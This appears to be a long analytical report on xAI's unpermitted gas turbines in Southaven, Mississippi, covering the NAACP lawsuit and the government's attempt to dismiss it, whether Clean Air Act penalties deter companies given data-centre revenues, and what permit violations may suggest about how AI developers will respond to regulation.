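Judge Brown scheduled a hearing on the injunction for 24 August 2026, but it had not taken place by mid-October. According to xAI's brief, she had said she intended to refuse the government's request to join the case but had issued no written order. On 18 September the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, treating the lack of an order as a "constructive denial," or a refusal in effect. The Fifth Circuit declined the government's request to halt the case during the appeal.

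In her 19 October ruling, the judge held that EPA's administrator may join the NAACP's suit against xAI but that the Clean Air Act gives the government no power to dismiss it on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The Act gives the right to join to the administrator, whom the Justice Department had left out of its June motion. The department added the administrator in July, which Kanu and Wittenberg described as correcting an apparent mistake. *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026) quotes the judge as saying that EPA's position as a primary enforcer "does not mean that the federal government retains complete control" over every case under the Act. She reasoned that Congress meant to let people sue even when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce"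 it.

The judge also found the government's September appeal premature, and gave the government until 23 October to file a formal pleading if it wanted to take part. On that day the government filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that the right to join a citizen suit includes the right to dismiss it, and that this suit cannot proceed over the government's objection. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) notes that the claim does not respond to the NAACP's allegations about the turbines. The judge had rejected the same theory four days earlier, so the government is probably preparing for an appeal.

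The federal government, which opposes the citizen suit in Southaven, has some reason to hope for a favorable ruling. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit's judges disagreed about citizen suits in a Clean Air Act case against ExxonMobil. Eight joined an opinion warning that such suits could usurp the executive's role. Seven joined another that saw no constitutional problem, partly because the federal government supported that suit, which is not true in Southaven. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* warns that the same logic might apply to citizen suits under other environmental laws.

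The NAACP's case continues for now because Judge Brown also denied xAI's motion to dismiss it. By late November, no decision had been reported on the injunction, the government's new claim or its appeal. The government has not ended the lawsuit, but xAI has benefited from the time that has passed, and it kept adding turbines until mid-July.

### Why officials accommodated the project

Mississippi officials have emphasized the project's economic benefits. The governor, Tate Reeves, calls xAI's expansion of more than $20 billion the largest private investment in the state's history. In a letter that the Justice Department filed with its motion, he warned that shutting down the turbines would cause an "immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy." He also objected that the lawsuit would upset the division of work between state and federal regulators. Southaven's mayor said in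 January that the project could bring more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in extra revenue for the city, the county and the schools. A hundred jobs is few for an investment of that size, but the mayor estimated that the city's share of the revenue would equal nearly a quarter of its main operating budget in 2028.

George Payne, a Southaven alderman, told Scientific American that it is "hard for any community to just say no and turn it down." He also said AI frightened him. William Jerome, the alderman who defended the turbines as legal, had signed a nondisclosure agreement a few days before xAI announced the project, so he could not have discussed it with residents beforehand.

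Memphis has linked its budget to xAI too. A city ordinance sets aside a quarter of the property tax from the company's facilities, up to $100 million, for public projects near two of its sites. The mayor has said that xAI did not ask for a tax break, although companies in Memphis often negotiate cuts of up to 75 percent. The money will benefit neighborhoods with polluting industry, and residents who want better schools or parks may reasonably want the data centers to stay. But an official who delays the project also delays money the city has already promised to spend.

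None of this shows that anyone traded a permit for tax revenue. MDEQ gave legal and practical reasons for its decisions, and its staff may have believed them. But when developers promise this much, regulators have the support of the governor and the mayor if they accept a doubtful exemption, and have to explain the lost investment if they reject it.

Staff shortages are another common explanation for weak enforcement. They might explain why MDEQ relied on turbine counts from xAI's consultants. They explain less about why it granted the exemption, because rejecting it in July 2025 would also have taken just one letter. The agency was also able to inspect the Macrohardrr site the day after it learned construction had begun.

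### Permission that follows construction

New Jersey and Georgia were tougher than Mississippi, since each found a violation and fined the companies. But Georgia later permitted VoltaGrid's plant, and New Jersey let DataOne run its generators and gave it time to seek permits.

Southaven differs in one respect, because MDEQ gave its written permission before the first temporary turbine arrived, and later extended it.

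Granting a permit to a plant already built without one can be sensible, because the permit adds limits and monitoring, and a sudden shutdown can hurt customers who did nothing wrong. But if companies that build early usually get a permit, perhaps with a fine, the next company learns that waiting for approval mainly delays its project.

Outsiders also prompted much of the enforcement, including the Southern Environmental Law Center in Memphis and the passing resident in Georgia. The clearest exception is the stormwater case in Southaven, where xAI had applied for the permits. When a regulator tells a company that it doesn't need a permit, the regulator loses the application, hearing and inspections from which it would normally learn what the company is building.

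## Are the penalties large enough to change a company's choice?

Economists usually approach this question with a model that Gary Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). Becker treated an offender as someone who compares what an offense would bring in with what it would probably cost. Applied to permits, a company that only weighs costs will build early if

*G* > *p* × *F* + *L* + *R* + *C*

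where *G* is the gain from opening sooner, *p* is the chance of a sanction, *F* is its size, *L* is the cost of lawyers, *R* is the cost of adding pollution controls later, and *C* is the cost of a damaged reputation, including lost customers. In this simple form, doubling the chance of a fine deters as much as doubling the fine.

The model leaves out companies that obey the law because they think they should, and companies that honestly misread it. It is still useful for testing whether a company that understands the law but feels no duty to obey it would have any reason to wait for its permit.

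### A day of revenue against a day of penalties

Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt of power. The 27 turbines in the NAACP's complaint had a combined capacity of 495 megawatts. At that rate, they would support about $5 billion to $6 billion of revenue a year, or $13.6 million to $16.3 million a day.

The maximum penalty under the Clean Air Act is $124,426 a day, according to the NAACP. If a court counted one violation a day, the maximum would be less than 1 percent of that revenue. A full year at that rate would total about $45 million, about what Anthropic pays xAI for computing capacity in little more than a day. If the court instead counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would rise to about $3.4 million a day, or 21 to 25 percent of that revenue.

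The table makes the same comparison for the fines in New Jersey and Georgia, using Cleanview's rate and each site's full planned load or generating capacity.

| Penalty | Amount | Capacity assumed | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southaven, legal maximum for one violation | $124,426 a day | 495 MW | 11 to 13 minutes |
| Southaven, legal maximum if each turbine counts | $3.4 million a day | 495 MW | 5 to 6 hours |
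| Vineland, fine on DataOne | $1.07 million, once | 350 MW | 2.2 to 2.7 hours |
| Covington, fines on VoltaGrid and Serverfarm | $42,500 in total, once | 90 MW | 21 to 25 minutes |

According to Hayes, the site's first phase had not opened when New Jersey announced the fine, so the Vineland figure overstates what the site was earning. The generators could supply only about 123 megawatts, and a data center running on that much power would take six to eight hours to earn the fine. Most of the revenue would go to Nebius, while DataOne, which has to pay the fine, earns whatever Nebius pays it.

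The Vineland fine can also be treated as a surcharge on electricity. The generators, with a capacity of roughly 2 megawatts each, had run for about 46,000 hours in total. If they ran at full power, the fine adds about $12 to each megawatt-hour. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (2026) compares gas-engine power at $125 per megawatt-hour with grid power at $66. A company already willing to pay $59 more per megawatt-hour for speed would probably pay another $12.

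In Georgia, the stop order may have cost much more than the fines. About three months passed between the order and the settlements. If the order delayed the data center's opening by that long, the lost revenue at full load would be about $220 million to $270 million, more than 5,000 times the fines. It isn't publicly known whether the order delayed the opening, since the building may not have been ready anyway.

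The stormwater penalties that SpaceX disclosed for its Southaven construction sites, up to $6.1 million, are also small for the company. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that SpaceX's AI segment had third-quarter revenue of $7.56 billion. At that rate, the segment takes in $6.1 million in under two hours.

### Where the revenue estimate comes from

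The figure behind these comparisons has little public support. Scientific American attributes the $10 million to $12 million to Cleanview, which publishes it without a calculation. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, had already given the same range per gigawatt in December 2025. It is probably the original source, so the three publications amount to one estimate.

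A later SemiAnalysis article, *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), may help explain such a figure. It estimates that renting a gigawatt of computing costs about $12 billion a year, assuming $3 an hour for each GPU, which implies roughly one GPU for every 2.2 kilowatts.

Contracts are a more independent check on Cleanview's range, which is near the bottom of what they show. Modo Energy calculates that Microsoft will pay the computing provider IREN $9.7 million per megawatt a year, and says Nebius reports $20 million to $25 million on four recent deals. Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, or about $5.30 per GPU-hour. At 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, that is about $21 million per megawatt a year.

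*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives a much higher figure. It estimates that a developer can earn $100 million per megawatt by selling access to its own models. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's own simulations and applies to a developer with a leading model and enough paying users, not to a company that rents out machines.

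Applying Modo Energy's figure for IREN to all 495 megawatts in Southaven would overstate revenue, because the figure is per megawatt of computing equipment and some of Southaven's generating capacity goes to cooling or stands in reserve. But even if only half of that capacity powered servers, the maximum penalty for one violation would stay below 2 percent of daily revenue at Cleanview's rate.

### Revenue is not the same as gain

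SpaceX doesn't keep all of the revenue from its AI business, which has been expensive to build. In the second quarter of 2026, the segment had $2.56 billion in revenue and $15.8 billion in capital spending, according to Fortune (2026).

Most of that spending no longer matters, though, to a company deciding whether to wait a few months. Once it has bought the chips, it must pay for them whether they run or not, and they lose value while they sit idle. The main cost it avoids by waiting is electricity. Modo Energy estimates that, at IREN's contract rate, power from on-site gas engines would take about 13 percent of revenue. A company that already has its chips could therefore keep most of the revenue from starting early, and might still earn more than it would by waiting, even if it paid the maximum penalty for every turbine. The gain is smaller for a company that could have postponed buying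 the chips.

Southaven differs from a simple rental business because xAI used Colossus 2 largely to train Grok. Training brings in no revenue directly. Its value comes from having a better model sooner, and that value is hard to estimate and could be more or less than rental income.

The gain also depends on how long the permit would have taken. Mississippi approved the permanent plant about eight months after xAI applied. If a permit for the temporary turbines would have taken as long, skipping it gave xAI roughly eight months of extra operation. The plant grew from 3 turbines to 27 during that time, so the gain was well below eight months of revenue at 495 megawatts. It would still have exceeded the maximum penalty for one violation a day if xAI kept even a few percent of the revenue.

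### How a court would count violations

The $124,426 is a maximum, and the total depends on how a judge counts violations. Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) gives the limit as a daily amount, as does the complaint under each of its three claims. But in its closing request, the NAACP asks for up to that sum "per day per violation." If a judge found one violation a day under each claim, the limit would be about $373,000 a day, still less than 3 percent of revenue at Cleanview's rate.

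Counting each turbine separately would raise the total far more, but it is somewhat inconsistent with the NAACP's argument that the turbines form one stationary source. A judge who accepted that argument could easily treat the lack of a permit as a single violation.

Judges have also disagreed about how many days count toward a penalty. In *United States v. Midwest Generation* (2013), a federal appeals court held that the violation of building without a preconstruction permit happens at construction and does not continue while the plant runs. That reasoning would limit the penalties for building without a permit in Southaven, but not for operating without one, which the NAACP also alleges.

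Even after counting the violations, a judge does not have to impose the maximum penalty. The Clean Air Act requires courts to weigh the size of the business, its compliance history, the seriousness of the violation and the economic benefit of breaking the rule, among other factors. In 2017, the trial judge in the ExxonMobil case that later divided the Fifth Circuit over citizen suits calculated a maximum of about $573 million and imposed just under $20 million. He later reduced the penalty to $14.25 million.

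The penalty in Southaven could depend heavily on how Judge Brown measures xAI's economic benefit. If she counted only what xAI saved on pollution controls, the penalty might be modest. If she also counted the profit from opening early, the benefit could exceed the maximum penalty, and the statute would prevent her from taking all of it away.

So far, the chance of a penalty has also been low. MDEQ imposed no fine over the turbines, and EPA has taken no known enforcement action. The most likely source of a penalty is the NAACP's lawsuit, which the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss. A company can lower the chance further by choosing its regulator. Pandey and colleagues say xAI introduced a new way of picking sites, "building at the border of two states to maximize the odds" of an early permit.

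### Shutdowns, refused permits and lost customers

Unlike a fine, an injunction costs a company more when the activity it stops is worth more. If xAI had no other power, shutting down 495 megawatts for one day would cost it more than 100 times the maximum penalty for one violation. A one-in-ten chance of a month-long shutdown has an expected cost of $41 million to $49 million, about the same as a year of maximum penalties at one violation a day. This makes the NAACP's pending request for an injunction a bigger financial threat than its request for penalties.

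SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its public share sale, warns that its data centers "rely significantly" on gas turbines and that growth depends partly on rules that permit them. It also lists "operational disruptions" among the possible results of lawsuits. Companies list nearly every imaginable risk in such documents, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely SpaceX thought a shutdown was.

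A judge has to weigh the harm an injunction would do, so a larger potential loss to the company can also make a shutdown less likely. A company that builds quickly enough may therefore reduce its risk of a shutdown, even while increasing the amount it would lose in one.

A regulator has more influence before the plant is built. In New Mexico, Oracle's Project Jupiter, a data center for OpenAI, was going to run on gas turbines in two separate plants, each with an emissions cap just below the 250-ton threshold. Holbrook and colleagues report that the state considered caps so close to the threshold unenforceable in practice, and the developer lowered them. The developer withdrew both applications in April 2026, after more than 7,000 public comments and a decision to hold a hearing. It now plans to use fuel cells, which would emit about 92 percent less NOx.

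New Mexico got that change without fining anyone. The delay was still expensive, because the project's planned 1.3 gigawatts of computing could earn more than $1 billion a month at Cleanview's rate. The new design has not solved the problem, because the state's supreme court paused its permit proceeding in August.

Permit problems also pushed the Vineland project toward fuel cells, but they increased the pressure to find power in the meantime. According to Cleanview, Nebius had to deliver computing capacity to Microsoft in nine stages, and seven of them depended on the on-site gas plant starting in 2026. A strict permit review may therefore encourage developers to use unpermitted generators if inspectors are unlikely to find them.

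Losing a customer could cost more than any of these fines. Anthropic and Google can cancel their deals with SpaceX with 90 days' notice, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Anthropic pays $3.75 billion a quarter, so losing one quarter's payments would cost as much as 80 years of maximum penalties at one violation a day. But xAI could probably find another tenant, and neither customer has publicly threatened to leave over the turbines.

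Scientific American reports that SpaceX still raised $75 billion in its public offering in June 2026, two months after the NAACP sued. This is weak evidence of how investors viewed the turbines, because they were also buying into the company's rocket and satellite businesses.

### What has deterred polluters elsewhere

Research on other industries suggests that damage to a company's reputation adds little to the legal penalty. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), by Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, studied how share prices reacted when companies faced environmental enforcement. The companies lost about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them, so investors seemed to expect little further harm to the business.

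Fines can nevertheless work better than one would expect from their size. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine for water pollution at an American pulp or paper mill cut violations among mills across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the improvement came from other mills, whose managers apparently concluded that the regulator had become more willing to punish. Nonmonetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

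This is the best argument for taking the New Jersey and Georgia fines seriously. Maurice Carter, the campaigner in Covington, told Swartz that a precedent would be "way more impactful" than a larger fine. But the comparison with paper mills is limited, because a mill can often reduce its discharges at moderate cost while it keeps operating, whereas a data center without grid power may have to stay closed until its permit arrives. A developer may not give up months of revenue to avoid a fine that would persuade a mill manager to repair equipment.

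Escalation may help where single fines are too small. EPA puts repeat violators of the Clean Air Act under closer scrutiny and fines them more heavily, so a plant's managers have to consider that one violation will raise the cost of the next. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), by Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer, estimates that ending this practice while keeping total fines constant would raise pollution damage by 164 percent. But escalation starts only after a regulator records a violation, and MDEQ has recorded none for the Southaven turbines.

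## What can permit violations reveal about a company's response to oversight?

Permit violations can be fairly good evidence of a company's motives, depending on the details. Judging by research on other industries, they are much weaker evidence of how it will behave in another field. Someone might argue that a developer that runs a power plant before it has an air permit might also release a model before finishing the safety tests that a regulator requires. This requires inferring a motive from the violation, for instance that the company treats environmental rules as a cost of doing business, and then assuming that the same motive would govern its response to rules on AI.

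### Estimating motive from conduct

A cost-minded company breaks a rule whenever doing so is profitable, like the offender in Becker's model. A rule-abiding company complies whenever the rules are clear, though it may use an exemption that looks valid. An outsider has to work out which kind a company is from its actions alone.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of conduct helps with this. It is the probability that a cost-minded company would act this way, divided by the probability that a rule-abiding one would. If the ratio is 1, the conduct gives no information about motive, however much harm it does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, uses the ratio as a multiplier:

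odds after the evidence = odds before × *P*(conduct | cost-minded) / *P*(conduct | rule-abiding)

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be cost-minded or rule-abiding. The company then installs a fleet of turbines without permits, after its regulator has called them exempt. A cost-minded company would very likely do this, say with probability 0.8, but a rule-abiding company might do it too, say with probability 0.4, because the regulator has agreed. The installation is twice as likely if the company is cost-minded, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the chance that it is cost-minded rises from 50 to 67 percent.

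Next, a federal agency publishes a rule that undercuts the exemption, and the company installs more turbines anyway. If the probabilities are now 0.7 and 0.2, their ratio is 3.5, and the odds rise to 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5 percent.

These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Most people would agree that a cost-minded company would probably have built the turbines. The result depends mainly on how likely it is that a rule-abiding company would have built them too, which is much harder to judge.

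Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that the decisions are independent for each kind of company, and they probably aren't. A rule-abiding company that accepted the exemption once has shown that it trusts its regulator or finds the legal argument convincing, so it will probably accept the exemption again. The observer should therefore use the probability that a company that has already built one fleet will build another. If that probability is 0.6 for a rule-abiding company instead of 0.2, the second ratio falls to 1.17 and the final figure to 70 percent, so repetition adds 3 percentage points instead of 21.

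| What the observer assumes | Ratio for the first fleet | Ratio for repetition | Chance that the company is cost-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two decisions are independent | 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 | 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 | 87.5% |
| A rule-abiding company that used the exemption once would probably use it again | 2 | 0.7 / 0.6 = 1.17 | 70% |
| The exemption fully explains the repetition | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| The exemption fully explains both fleets | 1 | 1 | 50% |

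The conclusion also depends on the observer's initial estimate. If the decisions were independent, an observer who starts at 20 percent ends at 64 percent, and one who starts at 80 percent ends at 97 percent. Two people with different opinions of Elon Musk can therefore agree on what happened in Southaven and still reach different conclusions about xAI.

### Other explanations for the same conduct

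Any innocent explanation works by raising the chance that a rule-abiding company would have acted in the same way.

Unclear law better explains the turbines that xAI installed in 2025 than those that came after EPA's January 2026 rule, which gave both a definition and a practical reason. In a passage that Floodlight quotes, EPA wrote that exempting such machines "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all." A company trying to follow the rules would have found it hard to believe, after reading that, that EPA meant to exempt them.

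Official consent explains more, because MDEQ never withdrew it. Even xAI's opponents put some of the blame on regulators. Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, told Floodlight that his group had hoped the Memphis health department would step in and that this "never happened." He added that he had perhaps been naive to hope for better in Mississippi. But a company can influence the consent it gets. xAI chose the state and omitted the number of turbines from its first email to MDEQ, so its exemption is a much weaker excuse than one granted on full information.

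A contractor may also make the decision without the developer knowing. This could well be true of Microsoft in Vineland, but it doesn't fit Southaven. The NAACP's formal notice of February 2026 lists Brent Mayo, the executive who had dealt with regulators in both states, as manager and authorized signatory of the subsidiary that owns the plant. The subsidiary shares a Palo Alto address with xAI, and the first name on the notice is Musk's. xAI's leadership therefore knew of the legal claim before most of the turbines arrived, unless the notice was never passed on.

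Pressure is another possible explanation. Every developer is short of electricity, and perhaps any of them would have done what xAI did. Evidence from another setting suggests that pressure alone can produce violations. *IRS Monitoring and Corporate Non-Financial Misconduct* (Ferguson, Hills and Krupa, 2025) found that when the tax authority monitored US companies more closely, they committed more violations of safety, environmental, employment and consumer rules, and more serious ones. The effect was concentrated in companies that were short of money, which suggests that managers were cutting costs elsewhere to pay expected tax bills. The pattern held when the study used a 2013 cut in the tax authority's budget to check that monitoring was the cause. xAI was short of time more than money, so the comparison is loose.

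If competitive pressure led xAI to rush its power plant, the turbines don't show that xAI is worse than its rivals. But the same pressure could also lead a company to rush its safety tests, so the turbines would be a reason to worry about every developer under that pressure.

Unlike the two imaginary companies, a third kind means to comply but keeps poor track of its obligations. The stormwater case in Southaven, where xAI had no exemption letter, may be an example. xAI might have started work early to save time, as a cost-minded company might, or because its construction crews didn't check with its permitting staff. Such carelessness would also be a problem for an AI regulator, though it calls for closer inspection more than for larger fines.

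### Conduct that separates motives better

Some kinds of conduct are harder to explain innocently than the mere lack of a permit.

One sign of how a company responds to oversight is what it tells its regulator, and when. A rule-abiding company that relies on a doubtful exemption has good reason to tell the regulator everything, since consent protects it better if the regulator knew all the facts. A cost-minded company gains by reporting late, when the equipment is already running. Companies can also keep quiet to protect commercial secrets, so silence toward the public is weaker evidence than silence toward a regulator.

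When a company repeats a violation after being notified of it, the repetition is informative because the company can no longer claim it didn't know. It is less informative if the notice came from an opponent rather than a regulator. Opponents threaten to sue over weak claims as well as strong ones, so a company that follows the rules may reasonably reject a letter from a campaign group that it would obey if it came from EPA.

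A company that expands during a lawsuit may expect to win, but it could usually have kept its existing equipment and waited for a ruling before adding more. A company that wants to stay within the law would find waiting attractive. Expansion is therefore better evidence of how a company responds to oversight than continued operation is, especially if the company has just lost part of its legal argument.

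The best test is how a company responds when a body with authority orders it to stop. The order removes most of the uncertainty about the law, and the company can no longer claim that officials consented. Suppose a cost-minded company would evade such an order 30 percent of the time and a rule-abiding company 2 percent of the time. Evasion would then be 15 times as likely from a cost-minded company, so seeing it would raise a 50 percent probability that the company is cost-minded to 94 percent. Obedience would lower that 50 percent only to 42 percent, because most cost-minded companies also obey when the penalty for defiance is large.

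xAI has not faced this test over its turbines. It may do so if the NAACP wins. The lawsuit asks the court to order the company to install the best available pollution controls, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*.

### Why companies comply

Companies can be both cost-minded and rule-abiding. In *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Winter and May (2001) tested several explanations for compliance among Danish farmers subject to environmental rules. They found that knowing the rules was critical, and that a sense of duty and the opinion of other people influenced compliance as much as calculating costs and benefits did. More formal inspections also helped, but only up to a point.

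Evidence about farmers may not apply to a company with lawyers and permitting consultants. Ignorance of the rules is a more plausible excuse in Covington, where VoltaGrid and Serverfarm said they had misunderstood what they could install, than in Southaven, where xAI had already been through a similar dispute in Memphis.

A study of larger businesses gives the inference more support. Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, examined 14 pulp and paper mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They interviewed managers, rated each mill on a scale from "Environmental Laggards" through "Reluctant Compliers" to "True Believers," and compared the ratings with water pollution records from 1998 and 1999.

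More committed managers ran cleaner mills. The correlation between management style and pollution was 0.76 for organic matter, 0.66 for suspended solids and 0.57 for chlorinated compounds. True Believers discharged an average of 1,288 kilograms a day of organic pollution, measured by the oxygen it uses up in the water, compared with 4,726 for Reluctant Compliers. The country or state where a mill operated made little consistent difference, although American regulators had a reputation for being stricter. Companies under similar rules can thus differ in lasting ways, and predicting a company's conduct from its record requires assuming such differences.

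The sample was too small for Kagan and colleagues to separate management style from other causes, and they had comparable pollution data for only 9 to 12 mills. They rated the managers partly on past actions, so the ratings do not measure attitude alone. Nearly all the mills complied with their permits. At the nine mills where they could compare organic discharges with the legal limit, discharges averaged 38 percent of that limit. The study is therefore better evidence of why some companies do more than the law requires than of why others break it.

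Two of the mills, both in the same American state, show how much a company's behavior depends on its circumstances. One stood in view of downtown offices, and its environmental manager met local groups two or three times a month. When a pipe burst and foam spread across the bay, the mill shut down and the manager notified the regulator and then the environmental groups. The other mill stood in a small company town, faced less scrutiny and polluted more. The first mill had become open to activists only after its management changed. A company's record is therefore a weaker guide to its future behavior once its managers or neighbors change.

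Enforcement against one company can influence others that already mean to comply. In interviews reported in *Motivating Management* (2005), a majority of respondents said hearing of sanctions against another company had led them to review their own environmental program. The news also reassured them that competitors who cheated would probably not get away with it. Southaven has so far given rule-abiding developers no such reassurance.

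### Companies that plan to change the rules

Some companies break a rule as part of a plan to get rid of it. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) use the title term for businesses in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. These companies operate in legal gray areas, grow "too big to ban," and mobilize their users for political support.

Their main example is Uber, whose service conflicted with taxi rules in many cities. In a 2016 draft of the article, Barry and Pollman describe how Uber fought a proposed limit in New York. It offered free rides to people who would protest at City Hall and added a button to its app that showed how long users would wait under the mayor's plan. Users and drivers sent the city more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor backed down. They also discuss Tesla, Musk's car company, which has fought state laws that require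 manufacturers to sell through dealers. Tesla did so openly, so this example does not show that Musk's companies break rules in secret.

xAI fits the description only in part. Uber needed cities to change their taxi rules, while xAI applied for a permit for its permanent plant and got it, so what it mainly needed was time. It also stayed quiet where Uber campaigned in public. The resemblance grew later. By October 2026 xAI was arguing that Grok could not function without the turbines, which is close to saying that the plant had become too big to ban. Its attack on citizen suits would also have changed the law for every polluter.

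*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) takes a more favorable view of such companies, arguing that their conduct can offer overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. A city that sees how people use an illegal taxi service may decide that the old rule was bad. This works only if the public can see what the company is doing, and in Southaven, xAI let its public turbine count fall far out of date.

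### How the three sites compare

The table applies the four tests to the sites in Southaven, Vineland and Covington.

| Test | xAI, Southaven | DataOne, Vineland | VoltaGrid and Serverfarm, Covington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Told MDEQ before the first turbines arrived, without giving a number; reported later additions after they were on site | No known notice before inspectors saw the generators; later gave the state a full history | Applied for permits months ahead; a resident revealed the early installation |
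| Repetition after notice | Yes, after the Memphis dispute, EPA's rule and the NAACP's letter | Ran generators without permits while seeking permits for other gas engines at the site | None known |
| Expansion during litigation | Yes, including 15 turbines after the NAACP asked for an injunction | No comparable lawsuit known | No expansion known |
| Correction when told | No order to stop the turbines so far; stormwater notices not settled by early November | Disputes the finding but promised to apply; not known whether the generators stopped | Settled in about three months and received a stricter permit |

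xAI does badly on repetition, although it asked Mississippi's regulator first and that regulator never changed its mind.

A fair estimate for xAI is probably between the worked example's figures of 70 percent and 87.5 percent. EPA's rule and the NAACP's notice should have made a rule-abiding company more hesitant, so the ratio for repetition should be higher than 1.17. But 3.5 looks too high, because MDEQ continued to consent. A ratio of 2 would give odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent. The stormwater notices might raise this a little, but carelessness would explain them about as well as calculation would.

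DataOne apparently had no letter like MDEQ's, its generators were far above New Jersey's permit threshold, and it was already dealing with the same department over other engines. If a cost-minded company would act this way with probability 0.6 and a rule-abiding one with probability 0.15, the likelihood ratio is 4. One episode without official consent can therefore be as informative as two episodes with consent. DataOne may have had a legal theory, and a good explanation of it would lower the ratio.

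The evidence is weakest in Covington. Both companies applied in advance, nobody has reported that the gas engines ran before the state stepped in, and a misunderstanding is a plausible excuse, at least for Serverfarm.

None of the companies that faced enforcement in Vineland or Covington trains frontier models, so their conduct is not direct evidence of how a developer would respond to AI rules. But it does make pressure a more likely explanation for part of xAI's conduct in Southaven.

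### Do violations in one field predict violations in another?

A company that clearly treats air permits as a cost of doing business might still treat AI rules differently. No research has examined whether developers with poor environmental records go on to break AI rules, which are too recent to have produced enough cases. The nearest evidence comes from accounting research on whether companies that break environmental or labor law also misstate their finances.

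*Profiling* (Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal, 2017) collected US federal enforcement actions against 4,621 companies over product safety, competition, labor and the environment from 1994 to 2011. It ranked each company against others in its industry and averaged the rank over five years. A company one standard deviation worse than average was 12.5 percent more likely to have to restate its accounts and 25 percent more likely to face enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over them. These increases are relative and both events are fairly uncommon, so most companies with poor records still had neither.

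*Non-Financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements* reports a somewhat larger effect for environmental penalties alone. The study compares companies penalized by regulators with similar unpenalized companies, using 48,946 company-years of data from 2000 to 2019. A company with an EPA penalty was about 8 percentage points more likely to restate its accounts in some later year, against a sample average of 22 percent, but no more likely to do so in the same year. The listed controls do not include company size, which could explain some of the link because large companies have more sites to inspect and more complicated accounts. Restatements also include honest mistakes, so some of the link may reflect poor record-keeping rather than a willingness to break rules.

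The link also appears between violations of different rules under one regulator. In *Noncompliance with Non-Accounting Securities Regulations and GAAP Violations*, Choi, Young and Zhang compared companies that had broken securities rules unrelated to accounting with similar companies that had not. They found that the offenders restated their accounts more often, but only after the other violations had begun. They could not rule out that an SEC investigation into one problem had uncovered the other.

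Aneesh Raghunandan's study of wage theft, *Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment* (2021), complicates this picture. Wage theft includes unpaid overtime and pay below the legal minimum. The data give start and end dates for each violation, so Raghunandan could compare companies before and after they were caught. Overall, wage theft had no significant link to financial misconduct. While the theft was undetected, companies were about 45 percent less likely to commit financial misconduct than in years without wage theft, a result at the edge of statistical significance. Once caught, they were 7.5 percent more likely to commit it, an increase of only about 0.3 percentage points.

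Raghunandan's explanation is that companies substitute one kind of misconduct for another. A company that already saves money by underpaying its staff has less need to falsify its accounts, and it may turn to another method when the labor regulator catches it. The timing is not entirely settled. *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?* (2019), an earlier summary of his research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reported that companies committed the two offenses at the same time.

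If substitution is common, a clean record in one field could hide violations in another, and stricter enforcement could move violations instead of preventing them. Companies caught by the labor regulator were about 16 percentage points less likely to commit wage theft again within three years. But Raghunandan found that being caught in the state where a company has its headquarters did not reduce its violations elsewhere. *Non-Financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements* describes later work in which Raghunandan and a colleague found that companies penalized over workplace safety in one state went on to have more violations in others. xAI's move from Memphis to Southaven looks similar, although the company had received no penalty in Memphis.

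### From turbines to AI rules

Public criticism of xAI's turbines has mostly concerned pollution and weak regulators, not AI oversight. Anderson, speaking on the same subject, told Floodlight early in 2026 that xAI was "gonna copy and paste and do it again," and by July the plant had more than doubled in size. Simon Willison and Andy Masley criticized Anthropic's lease but did not argue in those comments that xAI would evade an AI regulator. Musk judged another developer more directly. According to Willison, he wrote that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they make Claude safe and "was impressed." Meeting staff is a poor substitute for inspecting their work, but it is more relevant to AI oversight than turbine permits are.

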